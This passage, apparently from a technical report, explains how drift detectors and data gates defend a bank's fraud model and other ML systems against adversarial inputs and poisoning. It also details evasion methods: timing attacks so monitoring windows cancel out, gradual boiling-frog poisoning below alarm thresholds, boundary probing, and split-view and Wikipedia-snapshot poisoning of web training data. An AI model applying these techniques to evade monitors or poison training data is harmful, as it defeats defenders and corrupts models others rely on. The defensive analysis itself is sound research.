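Testing smaller groups of payments often works better because it raises e. In a merchant category with 1,000 ordinary payments a day, 50 hostile ones make up 4.8%, just above the KS threshold for a group of that size. In a category with 100 ordinary payments, they make up a third, and the test would almost certainly detect them if they looked unusual. However, testing 500 categories at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms a day. PSI would be worse in the smallest groups because it is prone to false alarms on small batches.

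### Experiments with altered images

The detection rate also depends on MMD(P, Q), which measures how much hostile inputs differ from ordinary ones before any dilution. Researchers have mostly measured this with images, usually in batches of only adversarial examples (e = 1). Results have varied widely even though these are the best possible conditions for a drift test.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) reported early success with the MMD test in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on MNIST digits, features of Android apps, some of them malware, and medical data from blood serum. For each dataset, they altered inputs with several attack methods and compared equal-sized samples of altered and ordinary inputs. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. Usually 50 altered inputs were enough,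 while ordinary data passed the test about 95% of the time.

In the exceptions, the number of digits the test needed depended on how much the attack changed each image. The test needed only 10 digits to detect an attack that shifted the whole image, and 100 to detect one that changed about 20 pixels per digit. A third attack, aimed at a decision tree, changed one pixel on average, and the test could not reliably detect it even with 500 digits. The MMD between these digits and the training data was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.105 between unaltered test digits and the training data.

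The test needed only 50 inputs when all of them were hostile. If the required sample grows as 1/e², where e is the hostile share, the test would need about 500,000 inputs at a share of 1%. At the bank's 0.05%, it would need 200 million payments, or more than five years of traffic. Grosse and colleagues also point out that the test cannot identify which inputs in a batch are hostile, so they proposed a separate detector for individual inputs.

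Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods, including the MMD test, against a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model give the wrong answer the attacker wants. The MMD test failed to detect the attack with 100 images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, it failed even with all 10,000 test images. The attacker did not know that a detector existed, so did not try to avoid it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

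The two results are compatible because the attacks differed in size. One of the attacks in the earlier study, the fast gradient sign method, changed each pixel of a digit by up to 0.275 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Across 784 pixels, this is a distance of up to 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack moved digits by an average of 2.05 and photographs by 0.169. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their approach is vulnerable to attacks of this kind, which take more computing power.

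The Gaussian kernel explains why such small changes are hard to detect. If an attacker creates each hostile input by moving an ordinary one a distance of at most δ, then MMD(P, Q) cannot exceed δ/σ, where σ is the kernel width. With dilution, the limit becomes

MMD(P, P_recent) ≤ e · δ / σ

Users often set σ to the typical distance between two inputs. If that distance is 100 times the size of the attacker's change, the MMD is at most 0.01, even if every image in the batch is hostile. Two random sets of 10,000 ordinary images can differ by about as much by chance.

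Carlini and Wagner also found that good results on MNIST can be misleading. Another detector had worked well on the digits because their border pixels are almost always exactly zero and the attack made them slightly positive. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such border, and there the detector found no difference between attacked and original images. The test data for a card-fraud model could have a similar flaw. Simulated attacks might produce amounts with fractions of a cent, which would be easy to detect but would never occur in real payments.

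### Testing the model's outputs

Rabanser and colleagues ran a wider comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or applying the fast gradient sign method, and compared samples of 10 to 10,000 images with unaltered ones. Their best method ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten output scores, rather than on pixels, with a Bonferroni correction.

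Averaged over all three shares, this method detected the fast gradient sign attack in 40% of trials with 50 images, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000. An MMD test on compressed images detected it in only 40% of trials with 1,000 images. Across all types of change, the output test with 1,000 images detected 84% of cases in which every image was affected, but only 54% of those in which 10% were. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may suit the 10% case better.

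Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Ten output scores contain much less information than an image, and many different images produce the same scores, so in principle inputs can change completely while the outputs keep the same distribution. The researchers thought this very unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker might arrange it on purpose.

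Testing outputs is less useful for fraud than for the ten evenly sized classes in these datasets. A successful evasion gives a fraudulent payment the low score that nearly every genuine payment gets. Suppose the bank's model normally catches 140 of the day's 200 frauds, and thieves then learn to evade it completely. Only 140 scores out of 100,000 move from high to low, so the KS gap is at most 0.0014, about a third of the alarm threshold and too small on its own to trigger a drift alarm.

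### Better statistics for small changes

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the failed CIFAR-10 experiment with six kinds of attack and found that the usual MMD test did indeed miss them. They gave three reasons:

- The Gaussian kernel measures distance between raw pixels and gives every part of the image equal weight, when only some differences matter to the classifier.
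- Earlier studies had not adjusted the kernel width to make the test as sensitive as possible.
- Hostile inputs may not be independent. An attacker can make many versions of one image, for instance, and the usual way of setting the threshold by shuffling records then produces too many false alarms.

Their replacement measures similarity mainly through features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, where images that the model treats alike are close together. The kernel is

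k(x, y) = [(1 − a) · s(x, y) + a] · q(x, y)

where s compares the classifier's features, q compares the raw images and a is a number between 0 and 1. The procedure uses part of the data to choose a and the two kernel widths so that the test is as sensitive as possible, and then runs the test on the rest. It sets the threshold with a method that allows for dependence between inputs. In sets of 500 images, the new test had the highest detection rate of all the valid tests in the comparison for each of the six attacks.

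This does not fully answer Carlini and Wagner, because the attacks changed the images more. In the main comparison, Gao and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. Over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the distance is at most 1.7, about ten times the 0.169 in the earlier study if both use the same colour scale. The ordinary MMD test also failed on these larger changes, though, so the new kernel did improve detection.

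Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that tests of this kind still need large batches. MMD with classifier features detected 91% of batches of 100 hostile images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues introduced two new statistics because, they argue, MMD mainly responds to shifts in the features' average position, while adversarial examples often change other properties.

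Variance discrepancy compares how widely the features are spread in the two windows. For a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a distribution P is V(P) = 1 − E[k(x, x′)], where x and x′ are two random inputs from P, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. The other statistic compares how much the features vary when slight random noise is added to each input many times. Adversarial examples often lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise should have a larger effect. USAD, short for uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, combines both statistics.

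The gain was large in small batches. With ten hostile images and changes of up to 4/255, the test by Gao and colleagues detected 29% of batches, while USAD detected essentially all. When the changes were at most 1/255, close in size to those of Carlini and Wagner, USAD detected just under 80% of batches of 50. These detection rates apply to attackers who don't know about the test, and attackers who do know can lower them.

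### When most of the batch is harmless

Even a good statistic can lose most of its power when ordinary inputs dilute the hostile ones. In batches of 50 images, the test by Gao and colleagues detected 83% of attacks when every image was hostile, 34% when 60% were, and 5% when 20% were. All the tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so this one was no better than guessing when 20% of the images were hostile. At that share, USAD detected 35% of attacks and variance discrepancy alone detected 78%.

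In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested shares of hostile inputs as low as 1%, but those inputs had changes of up to 8/255, which should make them easier to detect.

| Hostile share | USAD, batches of 100 | USAD, batches of 1,000 | Gao and colleagues' test, batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 96% | 6% |
| 5% | 27% | 40% | 6% |
| 2% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 1% | 9% | 7% | 3% |

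When 1% of the images were hostile, the larger batches contained ten hostile images each, and USAD flagged those batches barely more often than it would flag harmless ones. The bank's 50 hostile payments make up a share of its traffic one-twentieth as large.

The bank could do better than these figures suggest, because the reference set in the experiment had only 100 images. The test's sensitivity depends on the effective sample size, nm/(n + m) for n reference inputs and m recent ones, which cannot exceed 100 when n = 100. Raising the batch from 100 to 1,000 images therefore less than doubled it. Zhou and colleagues sketch a proof that the effective sample size has to grow as 1/e² if the hostile inputs stay equally different from ordinary ones, which matches the dilution arithmetic above.

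These results give a rough idea of how much data the bank would need. USAD detected a 10% share in 65% of batches of 50, with an effective sample size of 33. The bank's share of 0.05% is 200 times smaller, so the same detection rate would require an effective sample size 40,000 times larger, or about 1.3 million. With 3 million reference payments, the bank would have to collect about 2.4 million recent ones, which would take 24 days. This estimate assumes that a method for images works equally well on payments. It also assumes that nothing else changes in those 24 days, although something certainly will.

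Zhou and colleagues warn that these tests detect differences in the data, whether hostile or harmless. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of harmless new photographs, their two statistics flagged 8% and 10% of batches at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. With thresholds raised so that only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, the statistics still detected more than 99% of the hostile batches. That comparison used hostile changes of up to 4/255, and it did not test whether the stricter thresholds would work when only a few inputs are hostile.

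In the earlier MNIST results, Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 1.02 for blurred digits and 0.60 for the strongest attack in the same comparison. A harmless change, such as blur from a dirty camera lens, could therefore produce a higher drift score than an attack.

### Which attacks a drift test can notice

Drift tests are most likely to detect an attack that involves many inputs, concentrates them in a small part of the data or makes them look very unusual. Card testing, in which thieves make tiny payments with stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work, can do all three. For example, thieves might test 5,000 cards in one day with €1 payments on a charity's website, in addition to the usual 100,000 payments.

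The hostile share is then 4.8%. If only 2% of ordinary payments are for €1 or less, the KS gap for amounts is about 0.047, more than ten times the alarm threshold. PSI for amounts, using ten equally filled bins, is about 0.017, too low to raise an alarm under the usual rule. PSI on the merchant code can reach 0.19 if that code is normally rare. A test on the charity's own payments would give an even clearer signal, since the charity might normally receive 50 a day. The bank would learn about the attack that evening, long before the cardholders reported it, but the thieves would already know which cards work.

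The 50 payments that use those cards the next day are much harder to find. A thief can't add invisible noise to a merchant code, but can choose a common shop, a normal time of day and an amount that many customers spend. Each payment may then resemble thousands of genuine ones in every feature that the drift test compares. The distance between P and Q and the share e are then both small, so the bank would need far more than 24 days of data to notice the difference.

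## Attacks that stay below drift alarms or exploit automatic retraining

The card thieves in the charity example escaped detection because their later payments were few and ordinary. They didn't need to know about the bank's drift test. An adaptive attacker who knows about the test can time or shape an attack so that the test registers no change. Retraining gives such an attacker another way to attack, because it lets new data alter the model.

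### Changes that the windows cancel out

A drift test with two windows compares averages over time, so it misses any change that leaves those averages equal. Hinder and colleagues worked out exactly which changes these are. Take the earlier mixture of ordinary and hostile payments, but let the hostile share e(t) vary over time, so that the stream drifts. A window blends everything inside it, and its hostile share is the average of e(t) over the window. Two windows W₁ and W₂ therefore have the same distribution when

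average of e(t) over W₁ = average of e(t) over W₂

If this holds for every pair of windows the detector compares, the distance between them is zero under KS, MMD or any other measure, and collecting more data doesn't help. The converse of the theorem also holds. With unlimited data and a distance that separates any two different distributions, the detector catches every change that breaks the equality for at least one pair.

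Suppose the bank compared each week's payments with the previous week's, and thieves made 700 payments every Saturday and none on other days. Any seven consecutive days include one Saturday, so once the attack was under way, every window would contain 700 hostile payments and the comparison would show no change. It could still detect the start of the attack, when a week with 700 hostile payments followed a week with none.

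The invisible patterns depend on the reference window:

| Reference window | Changes that stay invisible |
|---|---|
| Sliding, as long as the recent window | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| Fixed | Any pattern that repeats once per recent-window length, if its average equals that of the reference |
| Growing | Any change during the initial reference period, if the stream then stays constant at that period's average |

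The bank's daily job is harder to fool this way because its reference month is fixed. Thieves who start after that month raise the average, and a test with enough data would detect the increase. Thieves who were already active in that month can freely rearrange their payments within each day. If they move 240 payments from throughout the day to between 3 and 4 a.m., the day's totals stay the same, and the bank will notice only if it tests the hour of payment.

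Hinder and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 records, using recent windows of 100 records and initial reference windows of 100 or 150. They ran an MMD test along each stream and recorded the smallest p-value, repeating this 500 times for each combination of stream and windows. All the streams contained drift, so a working detector should have produced p-values near zero. Sliding windows missed drift that followed a repeating pattern, and in 90% of those runs the p-value never fell below 0.27. A fixed reference of 100 records also missed it, but one of 150 records caught it with p-values of practically zero, presumably because 150 records cover one and a half cycles and so have a different average. The results disagreed with the theory in only one of the 25 combinations.

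Combining detectors with different windows helps because a change must then escape all of them to go unnoticed. Sliding windows miss repeating patterns, and a growing reference misses early changes that settle into a constant. In theory, this pair catches every change, because only a stream that never changes would escape both. Sliding windows of a week and a day work less well together, because both miss a pattern that repeats every day. Another option is a detector that searches for any change inside a single window, which doesn't have this weakness.

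However, the guarantee assumes unlimited data, so a combination of tests can also miss the small shares of hostile data that a single test misses, and each added detector brings its own false alarms. The attack is fragile too, because hidden drift may be numerically unstable, as Hinder and colleagues warn, and a thief who wants to keep the averages equal has to maintain the same timing.

### Malware that has to pass a classifier and a drift detector

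Some drift detectors score single items, so harmless traffic can't dilute an attack. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested two such detectors, CADE and Transcendent, which work alongside malware classifiers. CADE compresses each file's features with a neural network trained to keep malware and harmless files apart, then measures how far the file lies from the centre of each class. A file far from both centres counts as drifted. Transcendent measures how well a file fits its predicted class and how badly it fits the other. In these tests, it measured fit by distance from a decision boundary.

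In the experiment, the classifier labels each new file and the drift detector ranks the files from most to least drifted. Analysts inspect the top 500 and block any malware they find. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector ranks it below the top 500.

Yang and colleagues used two collections, Bodmas for Windows programs and Androzoo for Android apps. They trained the Bodmas models on 22,306 files and used 6,212 from a later month as new arrivals. For Androzoo, they trained on 45,489 files and used 4,103 as new arrivals. The analysts' 500 files were thus 8% of a month's arrivals for Bodmas and 12% for Androzoo, far more than most banks could check by hand.

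The attacker lacked full access to the defender's models but knew 10% of the training files, and used them to build substitute models. The attacker then used the substitutes to compute a single alteration to apply to all malware. The alteration could only raise feature values, because adding material to a program without breaking it is easier than removing material. In the Bodmas dataset, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

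Against the classifier alone, averaged over 30 runs, the attack usually worked. The ranges cover three kinds of substitute model.

| Collection | Limit on the alteration | Malware accepted as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Bodmas (features scaled from 0 to 1) | 0.25 | 78–79% |
| Bodmas | 1 | 96–100% |
| Androzoo | 50 features | 71–72% |
| Androzoo | 500 features | 95–99% |

Larger alterations kept improving the chance of evading the classifier alone, but beyond some point they could lower the chance of evading both the classifier and CADE, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data and CADE ranked them as drifted. Transcendent was less of an obstacle to alterations aimed at the classifier. These tend to push a file deep into the harmless side of the classifier's boundary, and Transcendent can treat such a file as typical even when it is very different from every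 real harmless file.

Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning. The attacker added a trigger to harmless programs, which the defender correctly labelled as harmless and used for retraining. With 100 such files in the Bodmas training set, the retrained classifier accepted 87–100% of malware that carried the trigger. More poison could again make the attack less successful when a drift detector was present. CADE's network has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them, and when there is no room left near the centre of the harmless class, it places files with the trigger further out. In one setup, their average distance from that centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network, the distance shrank instead, so a defender can't count on this effect.

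The poisoning test favours the attacker in one respect, since every file added at retraining came from the attacker, but the way those files were selected is realistic. The defender retrains on the most drifted files because the old model probably gets them wrong. An attacker who wants to poison the model therefore benefits from making files look unusual, because the drift detector then selects them for training.

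### Attacks that avoid the model's uncertain region

Another kind of label-free monitor tracks how often a model makes low-confidence predictions, on the assumption that harmful drift produces more of them. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, tested one such monitor, margin density drift detection (MD3), against an attacker who anticipates it. The attacker mixes a few probes into ordinary traffic, uses the model's responses to estimate its decision boundary, and discards any planned attack that appears to fall near that boundary. The model misclassifies the remaining attacks with high confidence, so they don't raise the rate that MD3 tracks.

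They simulated this on four datasets: artificial data, mouse movements of humans and bots, phishing websites, and handwritten digits. Each stream had 20,000 records. Probing began at record 1,000 and the attack at record 10,000.

| Monitor | Share of records labelled | Accuracy over the stream | Datasets in which it detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69–74% | – |
| MD3 | 0% | 69–74% | 0 of 4 |
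| Hidden second model | 2.5–5% | 85–97% | 4 of 4 |
| Error rate with all labels | 100% | 94–98% | 4 of 4 |

These averages include the quiet first half of each stream, so accuracy during an undetected attack was probably around 50%.

Sethi and Kantardzic propose the hidden second model. They split the features between two models, each accurate enough to do the job alone. One answers requests, while the other keeps its predictions secret. However long attackers probe the public model, they can't learn which of the hidden model's features matter. Attacks that fool the public model therefore often fail to fool the hidden one, and a rise in disagreement between the two triggers a request for labels. If the labels confirm a drop in accuracy, the system retrains both models.

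A small example shows why leaving features out of the public model can help. Suppose genuine payments have the values (1, 1) on two features and fraudulent ones have (0, 0). If the public model uses both features, a thief who probes it learns to send (1, 1), which is identical to a genuine payment, so no monitor or retrained model can separate them. If the model uses only the first feature, the thief learns to set that one to 1 but learns nothing about the second, so many attacks will arrive as (1, 0), which differs from a genuine payment.

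Suppose the bank's two models normally disagree on 1% of payments, or 1,000 a day, and chance moves that number by about 30. If thieves learn to get 140 more frauds a day past the public model and the hidden model still flags them, disagreements rise by far more than chance would explain. The same 140 frauds were too few for a KS test on the scores to detect. However, weekends and holidays might move the number by more than 140, and the bank would have to score payments with only half its features.

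Sethi and Kantardzic then ran five consecutive rounds in which the attacker probed each retrained model and attacked again. MD3 raised no alarms on two datasets and two alarms on each of the others. The hidden-model system, which re-split the features after every attack, raised exactly five alarms on each dataset and kept accuracy at 91–97% while labelling 5% of the records. However, re-splitting moves hidden features into the public model, where a patient attacker could collect them over several rounds. When the researchers kept the original split, accuracy was slightly lower and a few alarms were false.

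Half the records in these streams were malicious, compared with 0.2% of the bank's payments. In a smaller test on artificial data with 10% malicious records, the system could label only a tenth of the records it collected after an alarm. Random selection gave a retraining set with 10% malicious records. Taking up to half of the selection from records on which the models disagreed raised this share to 43%, and the retrained system performed better. The lowest malicious share tested was 5%, so these results don't show how well the method would work on card fraud.

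### False alarms that replace a good model

Many systems for streaming data adapt in two steps. When a drift detector issues a warning, the system starts saving recent records and trains a new model on them in the background. If the warning becomes an alarm, the new model replaces the old one. An attacker who can cause the alarm therefore also supplies some of the new model's training data.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream*, describe three ways to exploit this:

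- During a stable period, the attacker injects records that imitate a new pattern, and the system adapts to a change that never happened.
- During a real change, the attacker injects records that contradict it, and the system adapts slowly or not at all.
- When experts label only selected records, the attacker sends records that look new and informative. The experts may recognise them as fake, but by then they have spent the time.

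Korycki and Krawczyk measured the damage on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million records, six artificial and six from real sources such as network intrusions and sensors. They compared five established drift detectors, including EDDM, each paired with the same type of decision tree. In one attack, they gave 5% to 25% of records a wrong label at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, each a run of 250 artificial records that formed a coherent pattern.

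They also built a detector meant to withstand such attacks. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and raises an alarm when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To limit the effect of poisoned data, it reduces the influence of extreme records on training and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

The study rates robustness on a scale from 0 to 1. Its formula defines the score as performance lost, but its rankings treat a higher score as better, which would fit a share of performance kept. Averaging the published scores over the 12 streams gives the following comparison with WSTD, the established detector that ranked best:

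| Attack | Labels available | WSTD | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | All | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | All | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Wrong labels | 5–30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

False concepts did more harm than wrong labels, although they used far fewer records. A hundred false concepts of 250 records each make up at most 2.5% of a stream (25,000 records), while wrong labels made up as much as 25%. Korycki and Krawczyk report that under heavy attack, the models paired with established detectors did worse than random guessing. False concepts probably do more harm because 250 consistent records look like the start of a new pattern and can set off the alarm, while scattered errors look like noise.

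Neither attack was adaptive. The wrong labels were random, and the false concepts came from standard data generators that were not tuned to evade the new detector. The detector's lead over the others might shrink against an attacker who knew how it filters records.

Spammers have tried on a large scale to feed false labels to Gmail's filter, which learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked, so the case is evidence only that attackers target retraining.

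Input monitoring can't detect such reports if they change only the labels. A detector that tracks the filter's errors could make matters worse, because each false report counts as an error. Enough of them would raise an alarm, and automatic retraining would then train the filter on the spammers' labels. Spammers may not need many false reports. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

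### Poisoning a little each week

To avoid alarms, an attacker can spread poisoned data over several rounds of retraining. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, called this the boiling frog strategy. They tested it against a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, using data from Abilene, a computer network with 12 main sites. The detector learned the usual traffic patterns across all the network's links from one week of data, then flagged traffic in the next week that didn't fit them.

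The attacker controlled one site and added variable traffic along the route of the planned attack, so the detector learned that large swings on this route were normal. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. One week of poisoning doubled the miss rate when it raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and a 10% rise brought the miss rate to 24%. When the attacker instead raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading the detector reached 50%.

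Slow poisoning works because each week's model is trained on the previous week's data as normal, including what the attacker added. Giving the detector more patterns to learn didn't protect it. The same group later developed a defence for this type of detector in *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

The bank retrains weekly too, and its fixed reference month offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose 20 payments a day fit the gift-card ring's pattern of purchases at three in the morning before the ring starts, and 10 of them are fraudulent. A good model gives such a payment a 50% chance of being fraud. The ring then makes 19 undisputed purchases a day in the first week and adds another 19 a day each week, reaching 190 a day in the tenth. Only 10 of the 210 daily payments that fit the pattern are then fraudulent. Once the training data consists of such days, the model's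 estimate falls to about 5%.

Those 190 purchases would hardly affect the drift test. They make up 0.19% of the day's traffic, so the KS gap is at most 0.0019, less than half the alarm threshold of 0.0044. Even a PSI with two bins, one for this exact pattern and one for all other payments, would be only about 0.005. The poison is a tiny share of the 100,000 payments tested, but its effect on the model depends on the 20 payments it resembles. A daily count of payments with this pattern would show a tenfold rise, if the bank kept one.

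Some models learn continually, updating with new data instead of being retrained from scratch. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, considers them more resistant to traditional poisoning because they don't depend on one fixed dataset. It lists gradual poisoning as a subject for future research and fraud detection as one likely target, although Rubinstein and colleagues had measured a version of this attack 17 years earlier. The resistance is also limited, because many continual learners store old examples and replay them at every update to avoid forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that the system treats these stored examples as correct, so a single wrong label does damage at every later update.

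Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested whether a change detector can find subtly poisoned data before a model is updated with it. They attacked world models, which predict the result of an action and help simulated robots plan. Each model had learned from a million records and was then updated with 5,000 new ones, of which the attacker could alter up to 10%. The attacker chose alterations about as large as the model's normal prediction errors.

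The change detector, CUSUM (cumulative sum), added up prediction errors along each sequence of records. On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, it had an AUC of 0.864 against blatant poison and caught 40% of it at a false-alarm rate of 6%. Against subtle poison, its AUC was 0.509, close to chance, and it caught 8% of it. The subtle poison reduced the robot's score on this task by about 8%, from 1,784 to 1,641. On the hardest-hit running task, the score fell by 25%.

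These results assume an attacker who knew the model's design, its starting weights and how the update worked, which is the worst case for the defender. As with the malware, hiding involved a trade-off. In most tasks, attackers who cared less about staying hidden caused larger drops in performance.

### When a defender can separate poison from real change

A cautious defender could limit how far each update moves the model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied what such limits can guarantee. In their framework, the model's parameters after update t are the values w that minimise

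(average error on the new data) + ½ · ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where wₜ₋₁ are the previous parameters, and the defender chooses how heavily the second term weighs each direction of change. A heavy weight keeps the model close to its old state and blocks most poison, but also most of what the model should learn from real drift.

Hu and Duan studied when the model's excess error is certain to shrink towards zero as updates accumulate. This depends on how often the attacker poisons an update, how large the changes are, and whether they shift the data in a consistent direction or only add noise around the true values. A change is "limited" if its size grows more slowly than the number of updates.

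| Poisoned updates | Size of the changes | Consistent shift? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share of all updates | Limited | Yes | None |
| A constant share of all updates | Unlimited | Yes or no | None |
| A fixed number, however long the model runs | Unlimited | Yes or no | Error shrinks, if the defender checks updates |
| A constant share of all updates | Limited | No | Error shrinks, faster with a tailored defence |

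The fraud ring that buys gift cards every week belongs in the first row. Frequent poison with a consistent shift is statistically indistinguishable from a real change in the data, so any rule strict enough to reject it also rejects changes the model should follow. The proof assumes an attacker who knows the model and the data, and it shows that in some cases no method of this type is guaranteed to succeed. It doesn't show that every such attack works. It also covers only methods that look at the data and the model, so it doesn't apply to a bank that also verifies who made the purchases.

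Rare attacks are easier to handle, but even then a large update may come either from poisoned data that pulls a good model away or from clean data that pulls a poisoned model back. If the bank rejected every large update, it could lock in the damage from an earlier attack. Hu and Duan's check compares two consecutive updates and cancels out the influence of everything before them, which leaves only the deviations that the last two sets of data introduced. The system rejects an update that deviates too much. This catches only large deviations between neighbouring updates, so a ring that adds 19 purchases a day each week could still pass.

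## Checks on training data before it is used

A gate before the training job can use information that the defences studied by Hu and Duan lack, such as who supplied a batch, which accounts the payments came from and whether anyone has changed the file since. The gift-card ring's 190 purchases a day look like a new shopping habit in the payment data, but account records might show that they all come from 15 cards opened in the same month. If the bank limited each card to five payments of any one pattern a week in the training data, the ring could place at most 75 purchases there each week instead of 1,330.

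Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "data auditing" to mean both using filters to look for poisoned content and keeping records of which data went into training and where it came from.

### One week's payments at the gate

The bank's weekly batch holds 700,000 payments, about 1,400 of them labelled as fraud. A full gate takes the batch through six steps:

| Step | What it stops | What gets through |
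|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the source | Files from an outsider posing as the payment processor | Files from a dishonest processor, or from a thief with its login |
| Verify hash and signature | Changes made after the processor signed the file | Anything false or planted before signing |
| Check the schema | Missing columns, impossible values, unknown merchant codes | Well-formed records with misleading content |
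| Check labels and class shares | Mass relabelling of frauds as genuine | A few wrong labels, or poison with correct labels |
| Filter outliers | Isolated, extreme records | Records that resemble ordinary ones or each other |
| Quarantine or admit | Poison that comes to light during the wait | Poison that nobody reports |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. But an intruder can replace both the file and its hash if they are stored on the same server. The processor therefore signs the hash with a secret key, and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key. The joint government guidance of 2025 recommends such signatures for training data, and they protect model files in the same way.

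A valid signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data is true or safe to learn from. The fraud ring's purchases really happened, so they reach the bank in a correctly signed file. Because fraud labels arrive late, the bank could hash each payment once and log each label change as a separate signed entry.

The schema lists rules about the data's form, such as which columns must be present and which values each column may take. It will catch a negative amount, but may miss a switch from euros to cents unless it includes a rule about each processor's typical amounts.

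*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data with faulty content can still pass checks of its form. The paper examines a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to programs collecting AI training data. Of the code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for selecting training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. For text from another tool, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

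Label checks work well against crude attacks. A weekly count of 1,400 frauds varies by about 37 through chance alone, so relabelling half of them as genuine would cause an unmistakable drop, but relabelling 30 would not stand out. A random review would also find few wrong labels. Even with 700 of them among the payments marked genuine, a check of 500 such payments would have only about a 40% chance of finding any. The investigators would do better to review payments that are labelled genuine but that the current model scores as likely fraud. Those will also include payments by honest customers with new habits, and the ring's purchases will pass the review because their labels are correct.

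Many outlier filters flag a record if it has few close neighbours, a weakness that helps a patient attacker. In its first week the ring adds 133 purchases to the 140 that normally fit the pattern, and by the tenth week it adds 1,330. Each purchase then has more neighbours than before, so the filter is less likely to flag it.

The last step is to decide when to use each batch, as well as what to include in it. If the bank holds each batch for ten days, owners will have reported most of the stolen cards in it. The bank should also record which batches were used to train each model. If investigators uncover the fraud ring in March, the bank can then identify every model trained on the ring's purchases and retrain those models without them.

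### What hashes prevent in web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines datasets that mostly lacked such checks. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Anyone who trains on such a collection downloads the images again, perhaps years after its makers did. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can put any image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the makers and the later users see different content.

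In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. To test whether changing so few images could affect a model, researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model misclassified the targeted image as they intended 60% of the time. They checked two collections for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

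Hashes prevent split-view poisoning completely. A dataset's makers publish the hash of each image as they first saw it, and the downloading program discards any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets in the study now publish such hashes. However, harmless edits also break the match, and websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A looser hash that tolerates small visual changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

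Hashes don't help if the content was already bad when it was hashed. Many language datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, they were made twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour, and vandalise it just before. Editors might soon undo the change, but the snapshot would keep it, and every later copy would match the snapshot's hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though the estimate didn't account for Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing.

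A delay works better here. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied its trusted moderators' corrections before release, the moderators would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. This assumes that they recognise an edit as malicious. The bank's quarantine similarly depends on someone reporting the fraud, and although cardholders complain about stolen cards, nobody complains about the ring's purchases.

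### Mislabelled malware in an automatic pipeline

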